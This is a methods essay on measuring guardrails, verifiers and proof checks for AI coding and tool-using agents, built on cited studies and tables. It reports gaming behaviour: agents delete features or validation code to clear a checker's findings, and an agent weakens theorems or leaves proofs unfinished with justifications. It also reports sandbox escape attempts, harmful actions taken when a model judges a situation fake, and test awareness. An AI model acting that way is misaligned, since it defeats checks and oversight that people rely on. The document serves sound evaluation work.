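Suppose the harness lets the weaker agent in the table try up to five times and delivers the first output that the verifier accepts. Each attempt has a 35% chance of acceptance, so the harness delivers an output in 1 − 0.65⁵ = 88% of tasks. Compared with a single attempt, correct deliveries rise from 19% to 48% of tasks, but wrong deliveries also rise, from 16% to 40%. The share of deliveries that are correct stays at 54%.

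Retries lower the share of accepted outputs that are correct if tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the agent succeeds 40% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half. Its average success rate is still 20%, and 54% of the outputs accepted on the first attempt are correct. With unlimited attempts, the harness retries each impossible task until a wrong output is accepted, so only 38% of delivered outputs are correct. When Stroebl and colleagues assigned a penalty to wrong programs that passed the tests, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free, and for weak models it could be zero.

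Adding verifiers helps less if they miss the same mistakes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) considers an agent that is right half the time and verifiers that each catch 70% of wrong answers and reject no correct ones. If five such verifiers erred independently, 0.2% of the answers that passed all five would be wrong. With a correlation of 0.3 between their verdicts on wrong answers, that share would be 4.7%, about 20 times as high.

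Han's figures are theoretical, but real judges also share mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 were accepted by at least six of eight judges, and using the majority vote of nine judge calls instead of a single call hardly changed the results. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, majority voting improved results by as much as 4.8 percentage points. Han recommends adding a different kind of check, such as a tool or a model from another family, because more checks of the same kind miss the same errors.

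### Keeping the score separate from the check

An experiment can't use the verifier's verdict as its outcome measure. In the example with five attempts, a team that counted every acceptance as a success would report an 88% success rate, when only 48% of tasks ended with a correct output. The agent also sees why the verifier rejected an output, and it may then pass the check in a way that defeats the check's purpose.

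*Fixed or Deleted?* measured how often this happens. The experiment used 31 defects planted in 25 pull requests to open-source projects. Most broke a project rule, such as a ban on one layer of the code importing another. Claude Code, running one of three models, tried to repair each pull request five times without help and five times with findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker. The findings gave the location of each violation and the goal of the repair.

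Agents often removed a defect by deleting the new file that contained it, along with the feature the pull request was meant to add. CodeAssure's deletion check reports such removals to the agent. In a further set of runs, this check was switched off. The table compares two measures of success, the stricter of which requires that the code compiles and keeps its feature.

| Model | Help given | Defect gone | Repaired, compiles and keeps the feature | Runs that removed the feature, of 125 |
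|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | None | 38% | 26% | 13 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Findings only | 86% | 54% | 19 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Findings and deletion check | 91% | 69% | 7 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | None | 72% | 46% | 31 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Findings only | 97% | 70% | 29 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Findings and deletion check | 96% | 90% | 2 |
| Fable 5.1 | None | 80% | 45% | 44 |
| Fable 5.1 | Findings only | 100% | 85% | 17 |
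| Fable 5.1 | Findings and deletion check | 100% | 93% | 0 |

Findings and the deletion check together raised the strict repair rate by 43 to 48 percentage points. The deletion check's own effect depends on the measure. By the strict measure, it raised the repair rate by 15 points for Haiku and 21 for Sonnet, while Fable's gain of 8 points could be due to chance. When the measure was only whether the defect was gone, the check showed no effect for Sonnet or Fable.

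The deletion check looks for missing or emptied files, so it missed 21 Python repairs across the whole study in which agents kept the file but removed the validation code that the pull request had added. The checker's findings can also mislead agents. In one pull request, four calls to a function were broken and the checker reported only one. Haiku fixed that call and stopped in four of five runs, although it had repaired the whole defect every time without the checker's findings.

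The study's author is affiliated with the company that makes CodeAssure. The checker had each project's rules, including the types of rule that the planted defects broke, so the study shows what a checker can do when someone has already written the right rules. The same team wrote the checker and the scoring program, though the scoring program did not use the checker. Nobody ran the projects' own tests, so some repairs may compile and still be wrong. The agents that did not receive the checker's findings also had different instructions and only one session, while the agents that received them could have two. The test of the deletion check is better controlled because both arms had the same instructions and session limit.

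If teams have agents write the static rules, they should again keep the score separate from the feedback the agents receive. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckerBench*, gave agents 300 known security flaws and asked for a checker that would detect each one. The agents could test their checkers on the code before and after the fix. A hidden program then rebuilt each checker and scored it. On average, 74% of the checkers distinguished the flawed code from the fixed code, but only 32% met every requirement, including raising few false alarms elsewhere in the project and not hard-coding the known flaw. The 32% somewhat understates how many checkers were usable, because the requirements also covered the quality of the agent's working process.

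### Checks on tool calls

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested three checks on 580 simulated tasks, such as managing a calendar or looking up a customer's orders. One check looks for missing or invalid arguments, another for a required tool that the agent has skipped, and the third for redundant or irrelevant calls. If a call fails any check, the agent gets feedback and up to two chances to revise it. If it still fails, the harness blocks it and alerts a person. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, makes all three judgements, although the paper calls the checks rule-based.

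Without the checks, an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 failed 151 of the 580 tasks. With them, it succeeded on 30 of those but failed 2 of the 429 it had succeeded on without them, so its failure rate fell from 26.0% to 21.2%. Across six models, the checks raised the success rate by 2.8 to 7.7 percentage points. Safety instructions in the prompt changed it by −0.3 to +5.5 points and did worse than the checks for every model. A failure here means a wrong answer or a wrong sequence of calls, which usually harms nobody.

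The scoring was not independent of the guardrail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote the scenarios and judged the results. If it wrongly treats a tool as required for a task, the guardrail will push the agent to call that tool and the judge will reward the call. People agreed with the judge in 56 of 60 sampled cases, which suggests that it is generally accurate but doesn't show whether its errors favour agents with the guardrail. All but one of the researchers work for Vectara, which sells a platform for agents.

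Only two tasks were spoiled, which is also surprisingly few. Simply rerunning an agent with a 74% success rate on 580 tasks would turn about 26 successes into failures, and about as many failures into successes, even at the highest consistency that Mustahsan and colleagues measured in agents. Either this agent was unusually consistent or the runs in the two arms were not independent.

*RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) separated the scoring from the guardrail more carefully. Three people agreed in advance on whether each of 400 scenarios was safe, and four models attempted every scenario in four arms, for 1,600 runs per arm. In one arm, the guardrail judged only the agent's text before letting its tool calls run. In two others, it judged the proposed calls, and in one of these the agent could revise its plan after a block.

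| Arm | Unsafe actions | p-value against no check | False positives | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 10.6% | | | 70.2% |
| Check on the agent's text | 8.1% | 0.060 | 2.0% | 71.0% |
| Check on tool calls | 7.7% | 0.027 | 2.2% | 70.8% |
| Check on tool calls, with revision | 7.1% | 0.007 | 1.7% | 71.3% |

The last arm had a third fewer unsafe actions than the first, and this is the only result that would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for three comparisons. The data don't show that checking calls works better than checking text (p = 0.744), or that revision adds any benefit (p = 0.614). The best check may also depend on the model. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the text check cut unsafe actions from 8.0% to 2.4%, while the call check cut them only to 6.8%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the call check did better.

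The p-values fit about 1,000 scored runs per arm better than 1,600. Every model's rate of unsafe actions is also a multiple of 0.4%, as it would be with 250 scored runs per model. Verma and colleagues may have counted only the scenarios that invited an unsafe action. With 1,000 runs per arm, the 95% interval for the reduction in the last arm is about 1 to 6 percentage points.

The checks seem to do little to reduce completion of benign tasks, but the paper reports the completion rates inconsistently. The text gives rates of about 70%, while a figure caption gives 34% to 38%. Neither set falls when the checks are on. There was also little sign that the checks led agents to different unsafe actions, since none of the 31 revised plans switched to one. With no cases in a sample that small, the true rate could still be as high as 9%. The researchers work for Responsible AI Labs, which makes the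 guardrail.

### Giving both arms the same number of attempts

Guardian Agent Bench allowed up to two revisions in the guarded arm, but Naik and colleagues report no arm that allowed the same revisions without the checks. Some of the 30 rescued tasks might therefore have succeeded on a second try without the checks.

In *Fixed or Deleted?*, 41 Haiku runs, 46 Sonnet runs and 18 Fable runs with findings and the deletion check had a second session. Even if all of those counted as failures, the strict repair rates would be at least 36% for Haiku, 54% for Sonnet and 78% for Fable, compared with 26%, 46% and 45% without help. The second session therefore can't explain the whole gain for any of the models, although in this worst case it would explain most of it for Haiku and Sonnet.

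Verma and colleagues did include a fair control in a separate experiment on written answers. They took 426 answers that had scored below a threshold on their evaluator and allowed up to three new versions of each. With no feedback, 49.1% of the answers reached the threshold, compared with 60.3% when the model saw the evaluator's feedback. The feedback therefore added about 11 percentage points to what retries alone achieved. Without the control, the full 60.3% would have appeared to come from the feedback.

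When a separate safety-tuned model rewrote the answers using the feedback, 96.9% of them reached the threshold. That arm changed both the model and the feedback, and it used the same evaluator to guide the rewriting and to measure its success. When a different model rated how useful the answers were, the average fell from 4.70 to 3.65 out of 5.

For a coding agent, the number of attempts in the guarded arm varies by task because the run stops as soon as the verifier accepts something. One way to match the attempts is to pair the runs by task, so that if the guarded run used three attempts, the unguarded run on the same task gets three too. The harness also needs a rule for choosing which unguarded attempt to submit. Letting the agent review its attempts and pick the best is a better control than submitting the last one, because a team without a verifier would probably work that way. Submitting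 the last one makes the verifier look more effective than it is.

The budget should include the cost of the verifier. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, an average Sonnet run cost $0.06 unaided and $0.17 with findings and the deletion check, almost three times as much. The aided Sonnet runs still compared well with spending more on the model, since an unaided Fable run cost $0.91 and produced half as many good repairs.

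### What a formal proof leaves open

A proof checker comes closest to a verifier with f = 0. It accepts a proof only if every step follows, so a program with an accepted proof has the property that the theorem states. But the theorem may state the wrong property or rest on false assumptions about the computer.

Rinard (2026), in *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, looked for such gaps in Axon, a compiler for a small language similar to Fortran. Claude Code wrote the whole compiler and its proofs in Lean, under Rinard's supervision. A proof covers the basic translation of every valid program into machine instructions. The optimisations are unproven, but each must produce a certificate that it preserved the meaning of the program being compiled, and a proven checker discards the change if the certificate fails. The parts that read and write text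 are unverified, as is the model of the processor that the proofs rely on.

Rinard had agents test these parts on random programs and repair whatever they found.

| Part of the compiler | Protection | Repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Processor model and the code that writes out instructions | None | 5 |
| Code that reads and writes source programs | None | 4 |
| Optimisations and their certificates | Checked each time | 6 |
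| Certificate checker | Proof | 8 |

The first five defects are the most serious because they could make a compiled program give wrong results even though every proof was valid. For example, the processor model compared decimal numbers as if they were whole numbers, which reversed the order of negative ones, so the proofs held for the model but not for a real processor. Defects showed up in 82% of 8,200 random instruction sequences, even though the compiler had passed its 24 benchmark programs.

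Other assumptions can lie outside the model. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes a bug in which the compiler stored values in a register that macOS reserves for its own use. An ordinary test caught the bug, but a proof could easily have missed it because the model covers the processor and not the operating system.

The check on each optimisation worked as intended. One optimisation would have overwritten a value the program still needed, but the certificate checker rejected it, and the only consequence was a slower program. All eight repairs to the checker made it accept valid certificates it had been rejecting. Its proof guarantees that it never accepts a bad certificate, so f = 0, but does not constrain s. A compiler that refused every program would also satisfy the main correctness theorems, so Axon has another theorem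 stating that it compiles every well-formed program.

Agents can also change what they are proving. When a proof became difficult, Claude Code sometimes weakened the theorem's conclusion, added assumptions or left steps unproven and explained why that was acceptable. A harness that uses proofs as a guardrail should therefore keep the theorem where the agent can't edit it and reject unfinished proofs.

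Proofs also take a lot of work. Rinard (2026), in *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development*, had the agent build the same optimisations with full proofs and with certificates. The versions with full proofs took about 8 to 20 times as much working time. When the work of extending the certificate checker is included, they took about four times as much effort overall. The agent also repeatedly tried to make the proven optimisations do less so that the proofs would be easier. An experiment should count such reductions as benign loss.

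None of these studies included a compiler built without proofs or certificates, so they show which defects remained but not how many the proofs prevented. A team could measure that by having agents build the same program with and without the proof requirement, on the same budget, and then running both versions through hidden tests on real hardware.

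## Deciding what may be claimed and for which agents

A team that tests a guardrail should match its claims to the kind of evidence it has and name the agents and tasks it tested. Readers may take "the guardrail works" to mean that it reduces harm overall, even if the evidence shows only that it enforces its rule.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

| Evidence | Strongest wording |
|---|---|
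| Test of the rule | "The gate enforces this rule against these requests" |
| Controlled ablation | "The gate reduces these failures in these tasks with this model and harness" |
| Randomised field trial | "The gate reduces failures in this use" |
| Adjusted association | "Use of the gate is associated with fewer failures" |

The claim that a guardrail reduces failures requires a comparison of failure rates with and without it, so even a perfect score in a test of the rule does not support that claim. A field trial captures people's reactions to the guardrail, such as giving a guarded agent more access, but it is not always better than an ablation because it usually has fewer independent assignments and therefore a wider interval around its estimate.

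"Reduces" also requires an interval that excludes zero. To add "overall", the team has to count benign loss and displaced failures as well.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a threshold of p < 0.005 for new causal claims because false positives set bad precedents in a young field. At 80% power, meeting this threshold takes about 70% more runs than meeting the usual threshold of 0.05. The extra runs make sense for a public claim that other teams will rely on, but perhaps not for a choice between two inexpensive settings.

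The phrase "is associated with" needs an explicit caveat. In the experiments reported in *Hedges, mottes, and baileys*, people read summaries of non-experimental research written in either causal or vaguer statistical language. They rated the studies described in vaguer language as better designed and thought those studies supported policy recommendations at least as well. Similarly, many later papers cited the 2014 study of programming languages as if it had shown causation. A report on a guardrail should therefore add a sentence such as "These records cannot show whether the gate caused the difference."

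Even a randomised comparison supports none of these wordings if the arms differ in anything besides the guardrail. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Guardrails Look Effective*, simulated hotel sales between buyer and seller agents. One guardrail blocked questions about matters such as the buyer's budget, and the other stopped sellers from forcing optional extras into the basic price. In the first version of the experiment, the guarded agents also used a different offer format and a different procedure for choosing among offers. The table shows how much the two guardrails together changed the total gain to buyers and sellers.

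| Model size (billions of parameters) | Different formats | Same format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +87.4 | +7.2 |
| 3 | +35.0 | −13.9 |
| 14 | +28.8 | +23.8 |

With the same format, the smallest model's gain shrank by 92% and the middle model's gain became a loss. Zhu and Chang call the first result invalid and the second inconclusive, partly because they ran each case only once. Both verdicts are worth adding to the standard, because a team with an invalid comparison should fix it before debating wording.

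### What to report

| | Test of the rule | Ablation | Field trial | Adjusted association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Same requests with the rule off | Same tasks without the guardrail | Current practice, described in detail | Guarded and unguarded work, and who chose the guardrail |
| Failure definition | What counts as getting past the rule | What counts as a failure and who decides | The same, and how failures come to light in each arm | The same, and whether detection differs between groups |
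| Assignment | Who chose the requests | Order of runs, and a check that each arm got its treatment | Unit randomised, and how many complied | Causal diagram and variables adjusted for |
| Run counts | Requests of each kind | Tasks, and runs per task | Tasks and randomised units | Tasks, teams and repositories in each group |
| Interval | Upper bound on the share that gets through | Difference, calculated by task | Difference, calculated by randomised unit | Adjusted difference, with a sensitivity analysis |
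| Benign loss | Permitted requests blocked | Legitimate work lost in each arm | Work lost, delayed or withheld | The same, or a statement that nobody measured it |
| Exclusions | Requests that never reached the rule | Runs dropped from each arm | Tasks withdrawn from each arm | Records that a filter removed earlier |
| Data and code | Requests and rule | Logs, labels and scripts | The same, without private data | The same, and the query that selected the records |

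*From Proposal to Verified Effect* (2026) recommends a matrix that sets each claim beside its evidence. It also advises against putting the number of software tests passed in the same column as task success, since passing tests may show only that the guardrail's code runs as designed. For every set of runs, researchers should record the exact model, prompts, budgets, tasks, dates and scoring program. If two versions of a figure disagree, researchers should reconcile them or withhold the figure.

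*Principles and Guidelines* gives a one-sentence template that covers most of this. For the invented type-checker experiment with 490 paired runs, it might read: "On 490 maintenance tasks, the type checker raised the success rate by 3.9 percentage points (95% interval 1.1 to 6.7), compared with the same model and harness without it. Claims about other models, harnesses and kinds of task need further evidence." A claim that doesn't fit this form usually lacks a comparison or goes beyond what the study tested.

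The same framework ties the strength of a claim to how far outsiders can check it. At the lowest level, researchers describe what they did. They can then share their files, have someone independent confirm that the code reproduces the results, and finally have other teams try different analyses or collect new data. The framework cites research on social and behavioural science in which 74% of reanalyses reached the original conclusion, but only 34% came close to the original estimate. Readers may therefore have more reason to trust a finding that a guardrail helps than the exact size of the benefit.

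### Four published claims

| Claim | Strongest wording the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% | "Users saw 84% fewer prompts with the sandbox" |
| Typed languages suit AI agents | "Type checkers catch some of the mistakes in code that models write" |
| Committed configuration limits complexity | "Complexity rose less in projects with configuration, by a margin that chance could explain" |
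| The sandbox blocked every listed command | "The filter stopped all 20 attempts to run commands on its own list" |

None of this evidence supports the unqualified claim that a guardrail reduces failures. The controlled comparison of two permission gates, Caper and auto mode, comes closer. It supports the claim that Caper reduces harm in these tasks with these models, compared with this version of auto mode, as long as a note describes the tasks missing from the comparison.

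### Changing the model or the harness

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 19 coding agents' submissions to the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Nearly all the agents attempted all 500 tasks, and some shared a model or a harness.

| What stayed the same | What changed | Tasks solved | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent harness | Six models | 15.1% to 66.6% | 51.5 |
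| OpenHands harness | Six models | 46.8% to 78.3% | 31.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Two harnesses | 33.6% and 53.0% | 19.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Two harnesses | 66.6% and 70.4% | 3.8 |

Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that the model matters more than the harness, and increasingly so as models improve. The table exaggerates the contrast, because the spread among six models, some several years old, will usually be wider than the gap between two harnesses. A third harness running Claude 4 Sonnet solved 76.8%, which widens the smallest gap to 10.2 points. Each agent also ran only once per task, and Bjarnason and colleagues found that an unchanged agent's score can vary by up to 6 points, so the 3.8-point gap could be noise.

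Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, added the missing reruns of unchanged agents. They ran seven models in three harnesses and counted how many task outcomes changed between pass and fail. On 45 hard tasks, changing the harness changed a median of 13% of outcomes, the same as rerunning an unchanged agent. Changing the model changed 26%.

There were exceptions. The OpenCode harness trailed the others by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently because it did not let the model continue an answer that had reached the length limit, but it led another harness by 14 points with a DeepSeek model on the hard tasks. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, found a change that helped more widely. Shortening old tool results and responding to stalled work raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 of 169 when the model had little room for text, and it also helped three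 other models.

These figures can't be used to rank guardrails, because switching harnesses changes the instructions, tools and handling of text all at once. A poor search tool could offset the benefit of a useful guardrail in the same harness. The studies also didn't measure damage, only how many tasks the agents solved. Agents in two harnesses could each solve 70% of tasks even if only one harness let its agent delete files outside the project.

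They do suggest that a guardrail result can expire when the model changes, because its effect depends on what the agent would do without it:

change in failure rate = new failures caused − share prevented × failure rate without the guardrail

Suppose a check prevents 80% of a certain failure but makes another 1% of runs fail by using up their time. The check lowers the total failure rate by 7 percentage points for a model that would otherwise fail this way in 10% of runs, but raises it by 0.2 points for a newer model that would do so in only 1% of runs.

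This baseline can vary widely between models. Mehtiyev and Assunção report that on a task with a one-line solution, GPT-4 made 28 edits with syntax errors, while Claude 4 Sonnet, in the same harness, made none. A check that rejected such edits would have triggered often for GPT-4 and never for Claude 4 Sonnet. Models also differ in how often they try to get around restrictions. Anthropic gave its models simulated tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking out of a sandbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out in 70% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none.

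Newer models have already made some parts of a harness unnecessary. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached the limit on how much text it could handle. Engineers added resets that cleared the text, but Claude Opus 4.5 did not have the problem, so the resets became useless. A more capable model can also make a guardrail less effective. For example, giving an agent an access token with few permissions relies on the assumption that the agent can do little with it.

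The effect can even change direction from one agent to another. Zhu and Chang replaced the seller model with simple programs. The two guardrails lowered the total gain by 24.5 when the seller maximised its profit, but raised it by 18.7 when the seller forced customers to buy extras worth less to them than they cost. An average over several models could hide such a reversal, so a team should report the result for each model.

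### Changing the tasks

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three harnesses on 642 coding tasks. The task explained 32% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. The model's share would probably be larger with a wider range of models, but results depend heavily on which tasks a study includes.

A guardrail's effect can vary between tasks too. If a gate prevents failures in 5% of database migrations and in no documentation edits, a test with equal numbers of each will show a 2.5 percentage point reduction in the failure rate. A team whose work is one-tenth migrations and the rest documentation edits would get a reduction of 0.5 points. The team can estimate this in advance if the study reports results for each kind of task separately, but not for kinds of task the study left out.

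An average may also depend on a few unusual repositories. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined comparisons between leading models on ten public leaderboards. In more than half of the comparisons, the model with the better average failed at least one of three checks: whether its lead was reasonably large compared with the variation between tasks, whether it won on more than 60% of tasks, and whether it still led after a fifth of the tasks were removed. A guardrail study can apply the last check by removing each repository in turn and recalculating the effect.

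Success against a fixed set of attacks is also weak evidence about attackers who can study the guardrail and change their methods.

### Agents that recognise a test

Agents sometimes remark in their reasoning that a task looks like a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the other hazardous ones. If suspicion made it more careful, tests would understate how often it fails in real use. But an obvious hazard could both arouse suspicion and make the safe choice easier. *SayDo* found that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes, and in one episode the model guessed that the right answer was to refuse but carried out the dangerous instruction anyway.

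Anthropic found the opposite pattern when it recreated its models' break-ins in a simulation. The models took severely harmful actions only in runs where they had described at least part of the situation as fake. Tests might therefore overstate failures in real use, although models have also mistaken real systems for simulations.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports mixed evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Some experiments found that it makes models act more safely, and another found little effect. One outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being in a test so often.

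Searching the logs for remarks about being tested is not enough to detect test awareness. In six open models, Heidari and colleagues found that internal activity differed between test prompts and ordinary conversations, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign of awareness. The internal activity also barely predicted which prompts would lead to a remark.

A guardrail can show an agent that it is being tested. If a blocked agent reads a message that names an experimental gate, it may behave differently for the rest of the run, while an agent in the other arm sees no such clue. Using the same messages as in real work reduces this problem. A team can also run the gate in ordinary use without blocking anything and compare how often agents attempt forbidden actions there and in the test. If the rates differ greatly, the measured effect may not carry over to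 ordinary use.

### When to repeat a test

Harnesses change too often for anyone to repeat a full experiment after every update, so the size of each new test should depend on what has changed.

| Trigger | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Update to the harness or the sandbox software | A few forbidden requests, to check enforcement |
| New model, or a change to the default model | The ablation, beginning with the arm without the guardrail |
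| New kind of task, tool or access | The ablation on tasks that use it |
| Change to the guardrail's rules or messages | Tests of enforcement and benign loss |
| A failure the guardrail should have stopped, or a newly published way round it | The test of the rule, with that route added |
| A marked change in how often agents attempt forbidden actions | The ablation on a fresh sample of tasks |

After a change of model, running the unguarded arm first can save money. If the new model has no targeted failures in 299 independent runs, its failure rate is probably below 1%, so the guardrail probably can't lower it by more than one percentage point. The team can then decide whether such a small benefit is worth measuring.

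### Using a guardrail without proof

Some guardrails are worth using before anyone has measured their effect. If an agent destroys a live database once in 100,000 tasks, and each incident costs $500,000, the expected loss is $5 per task. A gate that costs 10 cents per task would then pay for itself by preventing 2% of these incidents. A live trial would need about 4.7 million tasks per arm to detect a halving of the rate, and agents in the unguarded arm would destroy about 47 databases.

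In an early version of Anthropic's Managed Agents service, code written by Claude ran in the same environment as access tokens, so a malicious instruction only had to get Claude to read them. Engineers moved the tokens to where the code could not reach them. Anthropic gives no count of thefts before or after the change, but the reasoning is sound. Such reasoning is weaker for a classifier, which can misjudge a dangerous action, than for a barrier that makes the action impossible.

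Reasoning from a guardrail's mechanism can still mislead. When Biagiola and colleagues blocked type errors as models wrote each program, all six models solved fewer problems, even though the constraint looked certain to help. A team therefore has to measure what a guardrail costs, even if it can't measure the benefit. If the database gate also blocked 1% of legitimate tasks, at a cost of $20 each, its total cost would rise to 30 cents per task, and it would need to prevent 6% of the disasters to break even. If the disaster occurred only once in ten million tasks, the expected loss would be 5 cents per task, and even a perfect gate would cost more than it saved.

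A guardrail can be a sensible precaution without evidence of its effect if the possible harm is severe and the guardrail has few drawbacks, but claiming that it reduces failures requires a comparison. Even a guardrail with a proven effect can have drawbacks too great to justify keeping it. A team that adopts a guardrail only because of how it works could write: "We block these connections because a leak would be severe and the block has few drawbacks. We have not measured how many leaks it prevents." Until it has measured this, the team should not relax human review or give the agent more access on the assumption that the guardrail works.
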